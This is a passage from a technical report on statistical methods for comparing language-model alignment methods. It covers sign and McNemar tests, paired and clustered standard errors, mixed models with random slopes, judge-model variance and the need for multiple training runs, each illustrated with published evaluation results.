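The curated data clearly helped on Team 1's own prompts, but the evidence is weaker on the other teams' prompts. There, SFT+DPO beat Baseline by 21 to 9, which is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.043), while SFT-Only beat it by 21 to 10, which isn't. This doesn't show that the preference data helped, because the two results differ by a single prompt and the direct comparison on the same 100 prompts slightly favours SFT-Only. The p-value for SFT+DPO is also one of six in the table and wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

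A significant sign test doesn't show why assessors preferred a model. SFT-Only's responses averaged 340 words and Baseline's 152, and longer responses tended to win. Sencar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of better content from that of greater length.

### Combining several assessors

Across the three assessors, SFT+DPO has 126 wins and SFT-Only has 94. A sign test on those totals gives p ≈ 0.04, but it treats three judgments of the same pair of responses as if they came from three independent prompts.

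Sencar and colleagues avoided this mistake by taking a majority vote on each prompt before testing, and got p = 0.166. They used a one-sided test, which means they tested only for an improvement. The two-sided value is twice as large, about 0.33. A two-sided test seems more appropriate because they suspected that the preference data had made some responses worse. They also report SFT+DPO's advantage over Baseline on Team 2's prompts as significant, but a two-sided test raises that p-value from 0.029 to 0.058.

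The majority vote also loses data, because the test left out the prompts on which no outcome had a majority. These were 25.3% of the prompts in the comparison of SFT-Only with SFT+DPO. An alternative is to score each judgment as +1, 0 or −1, average the three scores on each prompt, and analyse the 150 averages. This keeps every prompt and still counts each one once.

Agreement between the assessors was low. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.183 for Baseline against SFT-Only and 0.036 for SFT-Only against SFT+DPO. Team 1's lead preferred SFT-Only 16 times and SFT+DPO 15 times, although the paper describes the direction of the results as consistent across assessors.

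### Ties and shared failures

When SFT-Only was compared with SFT+DPO on Team 1's own prompts, only 11 of the 50 were decisive. A split of 9 to 2 would have given p = 0.065, so significance on the sign test required at least 10 to 1. The observed split of 5 to 6 is therefore no evidence of a difference and little evidence that the models are equally good.

An interval makes this clearer. If $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of all prompts that each model wins, the standard error of the difference between them is

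$$\sqrt{\frac{q_A + q_B - (q_A - q_B)^2}{n}}.$$

SFT+DPO wins on 12% of the 50 prompts and loses on 10%, a lead of 2 points. The standard error of that lead is about 6.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −11 to +15. Ties affect the standard error because they make n larger and the win and loss shares smaller.

A tie and a "both fail" have the same effect on these calculations but mean different things. Team 1's lead judged that Baseline and SFT+DPO both failed on 36 of the other teams' 100 prompts. That matters to anyone deciding whether to use SFT+DPO, but a win rate alone wouldn't show it.

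Prompts on which two models both fail can also reveal a problem with one of them. Team 3's lead marked 16 prompts as failures for both Baseline and SFT+DPO. On ten of these, the lead preferred SFT-Only to Baseline in the separate comparison. Sencar and colleagues think the preference data damaged some responses in such cases, although inconsistent labelling could also explain some of them.

### McNemar's test for pass-or-fail scores

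If each response gets its own score of pass or fail, the matching test is McNemar's. It uses only the discordant prompts, which one model passes and the other fails. With b prompts that only model A passes and c that only model B passes, the exact version is a sign test on b against c. The asymptotic version, which relies on a normal approximation, uses

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

In the refusal example from the start of the report, the SFT model refused 25 of 50 prompts and the DPO model refused 30. Those totals could come from very different patterns on individual prompts.

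| Only SFT refuses | Only DPO refuses | Correlation between scores | Standard error of the difference | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 9.9 points | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.57 | 6.5 points | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.82 | 4.2 points | 0.063 | 0.031 |

The difference is 10 points in every row. If a paper reports only the two refusal rates, readers cannot tell which row applies.

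The mid-p value in the last column counts only half the probability of the observed split. It equals the two-sided exact p-value minus the probability of exactly that split. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the mid-p test with other versions of the McNemar test in 9,595 scenarios of 10 to 100 pairs. With 35 to 60 pairs, the exact test's Type I error rate averaged 2.1% at a nominal 5%, while the mid-p test's averaged 3.7%. The mid-p test's rate did not exceed 5% in any scenario. The asymptotic test's rate often did, but its highest was 5.37%.

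The exact test is overly cautious, so it needs more data. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, it needed 49 pairs on average, while the mid-p test needed 43. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, and accept the asymptotic test if a false positive rate slightly above 5% is tolerable. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 guide to assessing clinical AI models, also notes that the mid-p test is often preferred for small and moderate samples.

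*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses two versions of McNemar's test that Fagerland and colleagues advise against: the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and a continuity-corrected asymptotic test above that. The library also offers a permutation test that randomly flips the sign of each prompt's difference. On pass-or-fail scores, this gives the same answer as the exact McNemar test, so switching to it doesn't help.

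McNemar's test takes one score per method on each prompt. A team with five responses per prompt can average their scores and use the paired standard error instead.

### The paired standard error

Let A and B be two models' scores on a random prompt, with means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. The variance of their difference is the average of its squared distance from its mean:

$$\operatorname{E}\left[\big((A-\mu_A)-(B-\mu_B)\big)^2\right].$$

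Multiplying out the square gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance is positive if the two models tend to do well on the same prompts. Dividing the variance of the per-prompt differences by the number of prompts $n$ and taking the square root gives the paired standard error. Equivalently, an analyst can compute the difference on each prompt, take the standard deviation of those differences and divide it by $\sqrt{n}$.

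If both models' scores have standard deviation s and correlation r, the paired standard error is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}},$$

which is $\sqrt{1-r}$ times the unpaired one. At r = 0.5, pairing is worth as much as doubling the number of prompts. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks, so pairing would make their standard errors 16% to 45% smaller.

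Pairing helps much less when responses are noisy, because it doesn't reduce the noise from sampling responses. Miller points out that this noise is unrelated between the two models, so only their average scores on each prompt can be correlated. The table uses Miller's earlier example, in which pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' pass probabilities on 50 prompts.

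| Responses per prompt from each model | Unpaired standard error | Paired standard error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | 9.1 points | 9% |
| 5 | 6.8 points | 5.5 points | 20% |
| Scores read from token probabilities | 5.8 points | 4.1 points | 29% |

With one response per prompt, sampling noise dilutes the correlation of 0.5 to about 0.17 in the observed scores, so pairing barely reduces the standard error. Pairing also helps little if all the prompts are about equally hard, because there is then no shared variation in difficulty to remove. If one method does best where the other does worst, the correlation is negative and the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one. The paired standard error is still the right one to use, because the comparison then depends more on which prompts the team chose.

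In this example, Miller calculates that pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/9 at a correlation of 0.5, but the paper's own formula gives 1/12. Detecting a 3-point difference therefore requires about 727 questions, not 969.

### Separating prompt noise from response noise

Wang measured how much pairing helps in practice. Rather than choosing one reference model, Wang compared every pair of models on each benchmark, using millions of scored responses, mostly to maths and programming questions. The analysis splits the variance of each paired difference into two parts:

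$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x\big(\operatorname{E}[A-B \mid x]\big)}_{\text{prompt noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(A-B \mid x)\big]}_{\text{response noise}},$$

where x is the prompt. Wang calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. In a paired comparison, prompt noise comes only from real differences between prompts in how far one model is ahead.

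An average over a few responses still contains some response noise, which makes the models' lead seem to vary more between prompts than it does. The estimate of prompt noise is therefore too high unless the remaining response noise is subtracted. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, using about 1,000 responses per problem from each model. With five responses per problem and no correction, the estimate was off by about 70%, and adding more problems didn't fix it.

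Noise from responses was usually larger than noise from prompts. On MATH500, the standard error from prompts was typically less than half the standard error from responses. It was about a sixth in an experiment that tested two training runs from the same starting checkpoint on 500 software tasks.

This means pairing and averaging work best together. Wang gives approximate figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with a model that solves half of them:

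| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged responses | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one response | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged responses | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

With one response per prompt and pass-or-fail scores, the total variance of the paired difference was close to p(1−p), where p is one model's pass rate. Two unrelated models would have twice that variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the compared models' scores. Readers can therefore estimate the paired standard error of a published comparison from the pass rate and the number of prompts. With 50 prompts and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for unrelated models.

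Wang explains the rule by assuming that both language models have the same chance of passing any given prompt and that these chances cluster near 0 and 1, so most prompts are easy for both or hard for both. The rule fails on multiple-choice questions when models are close to guessing, where their scores are almost independent. Lowering the temperature changes the mix of response noise and prompt noise without reducing the total. On one coding benchmark, response noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and prompt noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

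It's unclear how well these numbers carry over to alignment benchmarks. A model that always refuses some requests and always answers others has little response noise. Models trained to follow different refusal policies may also differ on individual prompts far more than two maths models of similar ability do. A team can check this by collecting several responses per prompt in a pilot.

Averaging over many responses can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and model B has a 61% chance. With enough responses, a test will reliably detect this difference, but both models are right every time if each one's most common answer from many responses is used.

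### A lead of 0.55 points on AlpacaEval 2

The same formulas can be used to check a published result. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces constrained preference optimisation (CPO). DPO rewards a model for favouring the better answer more than it did before training, but the model may still favour the worse one. CPO adds a margin that pushes the model to favour the better answer over the worse one.

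One of the paper's tests is AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each response with a reference model's response on 805 prompts. CPO won 25.15% of the time and DPO 24.60%. The paper highlights CPO's 0.55-point lead but gives no error bars for this benchmark.

Treating each comparison as a win or a loss, the unpaired standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2515 \times 0.7485 + 0.2460 \times 0.7540}{805}} \approx 0.022,$$

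or about 2.2 points. The lead is a quarter of that, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −3.7 to +4.8 points. AlpacaEval 2 actually uses graded preferences between 0 and 1, which vary less than wins and losses, so the true standard error is somewhat smaller. Even if it were half as large, the lead would be far from significant.

Pairing can't rescue the claim either. For 0.55 points to reach p < 0.05, the standard error would have to be at most 0.28 points, which requires

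$$1 - r \le \left(\frac{0.28}{2.15}\right)^2 \approx 0.017,$$

a correlation of at least 0.98. Anthropic's highest figure is 0.7. In Wang's simple model, even two sets of single responses from the same model would correlate at only 0.5.

Counting prompts leads to the same conclusion. CPO's lead of 0.55% on 805 prompts is four or five prompts. Even in the most favourable case, where CPO won five prompts that DPO lost and the two had identical results on the other 800, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.063.

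The score also depends on how the responses are evaluated. After the original judge became unavailable, Yang and colleagues tested CPO again with a newer judge. At the same margin setting, CPO's win rate was 28.36%, 3.2 points higher than before. The average response length also differed, so the change of judge may not explain the whole increase.

CPO may still be better than DPO, and other results in the paper are much better evidence for this than the 0.55-point difference. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, CPO's win rate was 32.6% and DPO's was 28.9%, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. When the researchers deliberately started from a badly aligned model, CPO led on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.1 to 7.9 points, more than two unpaired standard errors each time. These comparisons don't include variation between training runs.

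### The smallest detectable difference

A team can work out before an experiment whether its benchmark is large enough. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the smallest detectable difference is 2.80 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for power. In Miller's notation, the full formula is

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}.$$

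Here ω² is the prompt noise in the paired difference, σ² is each model's response noise, and K is the number of responses per prompt. The table assumes one pass-or-fail response per prompt and pass rates near 50%.

| Prompts | Unpaired | Paired, r = 0.3 | Paired, r = 0.5 | Paired, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points | 23 points | 20 points | 15 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 12 points | 10 points | 8 points |
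| 800 | 7 points | 6 points | 5 points | 4 points |

The correlations are between observed scores, so they already include sampling noise. Averaging several responses per prompt further lowers the smallest detectable difference. In Miller's example with correlated pass probabilities, going from one response per prompt to five lowers it from about 26 points to 15 on 50 prompts.

By the same formula, detecting a true lead of 0.55 points on AlpacaEval 2 would take nearly 50,000 prompts at a correlation of 0.5. The table's figures assume independent prompts and two fixed models. Groups of related prompts or variation between training runs would make the smallest detectable difference larger.

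## Mixed models: several methods on shared questions

A paired standard error is enough for comparing two trained models on one set of unrelated prompts. Many alignment studies compare more than two methods, use prompts written in groups, and collect several responses to each prompt. A mixed model can account for all of this in one regression, with fixed effects for the methods and random effects for things like each prompt's difficulty.

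### Prompts as a sample

The argument for treating prompts as random comes from psycholinguistics. Experimenters there tested whether people respond faster to one type of word than to another, using a small set of words of each type, and checked only whether the result was likely to hold for other people. In 1973 Herbert Clark argued that individual words vary too, so an analysis that ignores this variation supports a conclusion only about the words tested. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, describe how Clark's paper pushed the field to demand evidence that a result would hold for new words as well as new people.

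Researchers responded by running one test on averages per person and another on averages per word, but each test ignores one source of variation. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that in extreme cases either test's Type I error rate can be at least ten times the intended rate. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, applied the argument to experiments that use photographs of people to measure attitudes to race. They proposed a mixed model in which participants and photographs are both random factors.

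In an alignment study, a prompt corresponds to a word and a training run to a participant. Clark's two conditions had different words, because a noun can't also be a verb, but alignment studies usually test every method on the same prompts. An easy prompt then raises every method's score and doesn't bias the comparison. However, one method's lead may be larger on some prompts than on others, which limits the conclusion.

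### The terms of the model

Suppose each method gets one score per prompt and the prompts fall into clusters, such as categories of harm. The basic mixed model is

$$y_{icm} = \mu + \alpha_m + u_c + \delta_{ic} + \varepsilon_{icm}.$$

| Term | Meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
| $y_{icm}$ | Score of method m on prompt i in cluster c | Data |
| $\mu$ | Average score over all methods | Fixed |
| $\alpha_m$ | How far method m's average lies above or below μ | Fixed |
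| $u_c$ | How much easier or harder cluster c is for every method | Random, variance τ² |
| $\delta_{ic}$ | How much easier or harder prompt i is than the rest of its cluster | Random, variance $\sigma_q^2$ |
| $\varepsilon_{icm}$ | Everything else, including luck in sampling the response | Random, variance σ² |

The team wants the contrasts between methods, such as $\alpha_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha_{\text{SFT}}$. The random effects are usually assumed to follow normal distributions, and the software mainly estimates how much they vary.

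### Six language models on MMLU-Pro

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) applies this model to the answers that six open language models of about seven billion parameters gave to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. MMLU-Pro is a capability benchmark and is far larger than most alignment benchmarks, so this example only illustrates the method.

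Accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Six models make 15 pairs, and paired tests at the 5% level found five significant differences.

| Pair, better model first | Gap | Paired test p | Mixed model p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1, Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 5.3 points | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2, Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 4.0 points | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Mistral v0.1, Yi-6B | 3.8 points | 0.003 | 0.0034 |
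| Mistral v0.1, Qwen1.5 Chat | 3.7 points | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Yi-6B Chat, Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 3.3 points | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With 15 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033. Three pairs are significant at this threshold in the paired tests, but only two are in the mixed model, where the third pair's p-value is 0.0001 too high. Mandujano Reyes takes this as a sign of how much a close ranking can depend on the choice between two sound procedures.

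The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and the third with 0.05/13, or 0.0038, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Mandujano Reyes reports Holm results only for the paired tests, where the same three pairs remain significant. Those three also remain significant when the correction is applied to the mixed model's p-values.

Some correction for multiple comparisons is necessary. In a simulation with 400 questions and four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found at least one significant difference 19.2% of the time without a correction and 4.2% of the time with Bonferroni. Six independent tests would have produced at least one false positive 26% of the time. The uncorrected rate was lower because the tests overlap. A against B and A against C both use A's scores, so false positives tend to occur together.

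The correction should be stricter when the team plans more comparisons. Testing every pair of four methods means six comparisons and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083. If the team only wants to know whether each of three methods beats a baseline, there are three comparisons and the threshold is 0.0167. The team has to choose its comparisons before it sees the results. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is better suited to searching for promising methods than to claiming that one is best.

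### What happens without the question term

Mandujano Reyes first fitted the mixed model with a random effect for subject but none for question, which gave a standard error of 0.0157 for a contrast. Adding a random effect for question lowered it to 0.0130, close to the typical paired standard error of 0.0128.

The reason is visible in the residual variance. With n questions, the standard error of a contrast between two models is

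$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

Without the question term, differences in difficulty between questions in the same subject go into the residual. The residual variance is then 0.1834, and the standard error of the contrast is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.1834/1497} = 0.0157$. With the term, the residual variance falls to 0.1265 and the standard error to 0.0130. If the standard error of a contrast is close to the unpaired one, the analyst has probably left out the question term, which does the pairing.

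The mixed model uses this one standard error for all 15 pairs, while the paired tests estimate one for each pair. The paired standard error was smaller for Yi-6B against its own chat version (0.0113) than for Mistral v0.1 against Qwen1.5 Chat (0.0140), because related models tend to get the same questions right. An alignment study that compares several fine-tuned versions of one base model with an unrelated model will have the same pattern, and the single standard error will be too large for some pairs and too small for others. Separate paired tests with a Holm correction avoid this.

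### With two methods, the paired t-test again

If there are only two methods and no missing scores, the mixed model adds nothing to a paired t-test. Subtracting one method's equation from the other's on the same prompt gives

$$y_{icA} - y_{icB} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\varepsilon_{icA} - \varepsilon_{icB}).$$

The average, the cluster effect and the prompt effect cancel in each per-prompt difference, leaving the difference between the methods plus noise with variance 2σ². The standard fitting method estimates 2σ² by the sample variance of these differences. Dividing this estimate by n and taking the square root gives the paired standard error.

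We can check this with the refusal example. Suppose the SFT model alone refuses three of the 50 prompts, the DPO model alone refuses eight, and the two agree on the other 39. The average difference is 0.10. The squared differences add up to 11, so the sample variance of the differences is (11 − 50 × 0.10²)/49 = 0.214. The mixed model's residual variance is half of that, 0.107, so the standard error of the average difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.107/50}$, or 6.5 percentage points, the same as the paired formula gave.

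The exception is when two methods' scores are negatively correlated across prompts. The best-fitting prompt variance would then be negative, but software doesn't allow that, so it sets the variance to zero and reports an unpaired standard error, which is too small in this case.

A mixed model is useful when some responses are missing, when there are more than two methods, or when the team wants to know where the variation comes from. It can also handle related prompts, though the basic version above doesn't do so when comparing methods.

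### Related prompts and clustered standard errors

Teams often write several versions of one prompt. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning on harmful medical advice changed two models' attitudes to things like being shut down. Each of two test sets had 30 questions in six paraphrases, for a total of 180 prompts per set. Kaplan treated the question as the independent unit, because a model that accepts shutdown in one wording will probably accept it in another.

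Clustered standard errors correct for this without a mixed model. Miller recommends them for groups of related questions. If $d_{ic}$ is the difference between two methods on prompt i of cluster c, and $\text{SE}_0$ is the ordinary paired standard error, the clustered version is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_0^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (d_{ic} - \bar d)(d_{jc} - \bar d)}.$$

For each pair of prompts in the same cluster, the added term multiplies the two prompts' deviations from the average difference. If one method's lead is unusually large on both prompts, or unusually small on both, the product is positive and the standard error grows. Statisticians call this approach design-based because it relies on how the team grouped the prompts and makes no assumption about how cluster effects are distributed.

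With clusters of equal size g, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + (g-1)\rho}$, where ρ is the correlation between differences in the same cluster. If ρ were 0.5 for Kaplan's six paraphrases, the factor would be 1.87, and the 180 prompts would give about as much information as 51 unrelated ones.

The mixed model generalises this formula, as Mandujano Reyes says, for the average score of a single language model, but not for a comparison between methods. The cluster effect $u_c$ is the same for every method, so it cancels in the difference, and the basic model can't represent a lead that varies from cluster to cluster. On MMLU-Pro, the 14 subjects therefore had no effect on the final contrasts, and the test of whether any of the six models differed gave exactly the same result with and without the subject effects.

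Such a model needs another random effect, $v_{cm}$, for how well method m does on cluster c in particular. These effects can be large. In the Islamic ethics study by Sencar and colleagues, one assessor preferred SFT-Only to Baseline far more often on one team's prompts than on the other teams' prompts. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models in dozens of languages. On reasoning tasks, 46.3% of the variance came from particular models doing well on particular benchmarks, more than came from some models being better overall.

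Suppose one model's lead over another on MMLU-Pro had a standard deviation of three points across subjects. With 14 subjects of equal size, the variance of the contrast would rise from 0.0130² to 0.0130² + 0.03²/14, and its standard error from 1.30 to 1.53 points. Only the largest of the three significant gaps would then remain significant after the correction. Clark's question about items also applies to subjects, and a team needs the extra term only if it wants to generalise beyond these 14.

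### Repeated responses and random slopes

The same problem arises within a single prompt when a team collects several responses from each method. The model then needs a term $w_{im}$ for how well method m does on prompt i in particular:

$$y_{imk} = \mu + \alpha_m + \delta_i + w_{im} + \varepsilon_{imk},$$

where k numbers the responses. Analysts call δ a random intercept, because it moves all methods up or down together. They call $w$ a random slope when it lets the effect of the method vary between prompts.

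A model with only random intercepts treats the difference between the methods as identical on every prompt. Each extra response then counts as new evidence about that difference, even if it comes from a prompt the team has already sampled many times. The correct variance for n prompts and K responses is

$$\frac{2\sigma_w^2 + 2\sigma^2/K}{n},$$

where more responses shrink only the second part, as in Miller's formula for a single score.

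The table uses Miller's example of pass-or-fail scores on 50 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' pass probabilities. This gives $2\sigma_w^2 = 1/12$ and $\sigma^2 = 1/6$. The last column shows how often a test at the 5% level would report a difference between methods that are equally good on average.

| Responses per prompt | Correct standard error | Intercepts only | Type I error, intercepts only |
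|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 points | 9.1 points | About 5% |
| 5 | 5.5 points | 3.9 points | About 16% |
| 20 | 4.5 points | 1.9 points | About 40% |

The intercept-only analysis gets worse as the number of responses per prompt increases. With one response per prompt, the random slope isn't needed, because the residual already includes its variation and the data couldn't separate the two. If every method has the same number of responses to every prompt, the simplest remedy is to average each method's responses to each prompt and analyse the averages, which gives the correct standard error without a random slope.

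### How many slopes to include

Barr and colleagues recommend the "maximal" model, which includes every random slope the experimental design calls for. Under their rule, an effect needs a random slope whenever the data contain more than one observation per unit in each condition. They warn that intercept-only models can have "catastrophically high" Type I error rates. They also object to using the data to choose which slopes to include, because tests on small datasets often miss a slope that exists, and because there are so many selection procedures that researchers can pick a convenient one.

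Critics reply that the maximal model wastes power. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, simulated an experiment in which 50 people respond to 20 items under two conditions. When the true effect was the same for every person and item, the maximal model detected it 36.4% of the time and the intercept-only model 45.5%. The maximal model's Type I error rate was 3.0%, so its test was stricter than necessary. They propose starting with the maximal model and removing terms that the data don't support, with a lenient threshold for keeping a term. When the effect varied little between people and items, this gave more power than the maximal model with a similar Type I error rate.

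For alignment benchmarks, the argument for maximal models is stronger, at least for the method-by-prompt slope. In the simulation, including the slope reduced power by nine points when a method's lead was exactly the same on every prompt. There is little reason to expect such a constant lead when two methods teach different refusal policies. Leaving out a slope that exists can raise the false positive rate threefold or more, as the table above shows.

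The critics' argument is stronger for the additional terms in a complicated design, which may be too many for the software to estimate. One way to limit the analyst's freedom is to decide in advance the order in which terms will be dropped. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infants in many laboratories, planned to drop the slopes for less central effects first and the random intercepts last. Barr and colleagues also consider the opposite order, dropping the intercept and keeping the slope for the effect under test, because only the slope protects against false positives.

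### Pass-or-fail scores and ratings

A linear mixed model can predict a refusal rate above 100%. A logistic mixed model avoids this by using log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_{icm}}{1-p_{icm}} = \mu + \alpha_m + u_c + \delta_{ic}.$$

There is no residual term, because the randomness of a pass-or-fail response follows from p. Random slopes enter as before.

Keller and colleagues recommend mixed models for AI benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of their work, describes fitting them to the answers of 22 language models. The resulting intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages, but they depend on more assumptions. Mixed models also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of language models scored about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but on one task they answered each question more consistently and their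 accuracy varied more between questions.

The coefficients describe a method's effect on a single prompt, which is larger than its effect on the overall pass rate. Suppose a method adds one logit on every prompt, and prompts vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of two logits. On a prompt that starts at 50%, the pass rate rises to 73%. Averaged over all prompts, it rises from 50% to only about 65%, because many prompts start near 0% or 100% and barely change. A team should convert its results into average pass rates before reporting them. The model also gives no finite estimate for a method that refuses every prompt every time.

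Ratings need another version, since the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 6 to 7. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six language models rate on a scale from 1 to 7 how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good. The models answered alone or after a discussion between two or three copies. This compares conditions rather than alignment methods, but the analysis would be the same. They used an ordinal mixed model,

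$$\ln\frac{P(Y \le k)}{P(Y > k)} = \kappa_k - \beta\,\text{Group} + b_{0i} + b_{1i}\,\text{Rep},$$

in which each threshold $\kappa_k$ marks the boundary between one rating and the next, and the data determine how far apart the boundaries are. The intercept $b_{0i}$ belongs to dilemma i, and Rep numbers the repetitions.

The estimate of β was 0.31, with a standard error of 0.046, so discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by $e^{0.31}$, or 1.36. But the model includes a random slope only for the repetition number, not for discussion. The standard error is therefore calculated as if discussion had the same effect in every dilemma, although Keshmirian and colleagues found a clear effect in dilemmas about harming someone directly and none in the less personal ones. Adding a random slope for discussion (the Group variable) would probably widen the interval, but the effect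 might well remain significant. With 20 dilemmas, it would have to vary across dilemmas with a standard deviation of about 0.7 logits before it stopped being significant.

### Singular fits and too few clusters

Small benchmarks often don't contain enough information to estimate the random effects. The software may then report a singular fit, which usually means that it has set a variance to zero or a correlation to 1 or −1. Mandujano Reyes simulated pass-or-fail answers with weak clustering, and the fit set both variances to zero, which reduced the mixed model to an ordinary regression that ignored the clustering. An estimate of zero from a few dozen prompts is weak evidence that the true variance is zero. If the design calls for a random effect, averaging within prompts or clusters is safer than accepting the standard error from the model without it.

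The precision of an estimate of the variance between clusters depends on the number of clusters, no matter how many responses there are. Even if cluster effects were normally distributed and measured perfectly, a 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate with 14 clusters, and from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate with three.

*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how fragile such estimates are. The study scored 12,933 chatbot answers about companies, in eight languages and from three providers. Language accounted for 26.5% of the variance, but only 5.1% when the English answers were removed. Removing any other language left the share between 26.8% and 28.0%, so English had produced most of the result. The software also gave a warning that some variances were at the edge of their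 possible range.

Clustered standard errors have the same problem. With a single cluster, the formula gives a standard error of zero, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. With three equal clusters, it underestimates the variance by about a third. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small and should be closer to 4.3, the value for a t distribution with two degrees of freedom. A benchmark with three categories of harm can support conclusions about those three, which the team can report separately, but it provides very little evidence about harm in general.

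### Judge models and prompt wording

Besides different prompts, an evaluation could have used a different judge model, instruction wording or temperature. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used mixed models to measure how much results depend on these three choices. In the applications to safety ratings and political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were about two to three times as wide.

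The safety data came from 36 prompts in AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests. Four language models answered the prompts, and three judge models rated the answers. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall score. Disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%, and the wording of the instructions on its own for less than 0.5%.

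More data can't fix the error that comes from relying on one judge and one wording. Messing simulated evaluations on Chatbot Arena, with a judge model replacing the people who vote on which of two responses is better. With one judge and one wording, a conventional 95% interval had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons, but only 78% at 2,000. As comparisons were added, the interval narrowed around the result for that judge and wording, which differed from the average over all judges and wordings.

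These figures probably overstate the problem for a comparison of two alignment methods, because most of them concern the level of a score, such as how safe a model is. If the same judge rates both methods, its general leniency cancels out, as Kaplan points out for models tested before and after fine-tuning. A judge's preference for one method's style, such as longer answers, doesn't cancel out, and Messing's analysis doesn't measure that interaction. Three judges are also very few for estimating a variance. The corrected intervals are deliberately conservative because they allow for judges outside the panel, and they had 99% to 100% coverage for the average of the fixed panel.

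Another of Messing's examples compares models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 computer tasks. The leaderboard's intervals reflect only reruns of those tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added uncertainty about the choice of tasks and of the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The published ranking of neighbours is therefore much less certain than it looks, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal.

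On the safety data, Messing projects that averaging over three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with using one of each, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduce the error by only another 5%.

### One training run per method

Clark's contemporaries generalised to new people without checking whether their results held for new words. Alignment researchers tend to make the opposite mistake of allowing for new prompts but assuming that one training run represents the method.

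A mixed model can include an effect $r_{mj}$ for run j of method m, but this effect can't be estimated with only one run per method. Every score from the DPO model contains the sum $\alpha_{\text{DPO}} + r_{\text{DPO}}$, so the two terms can't be separated. A 10-point advantage could come entirely from the method or entirely from a lucky seed, and both explanations would fit the data equally well. Barr and colleagues call such a model unidentifiable. If the software drops the run effect, it will report a standard error for the difference between two particular models, labeled as a difference between two methods.

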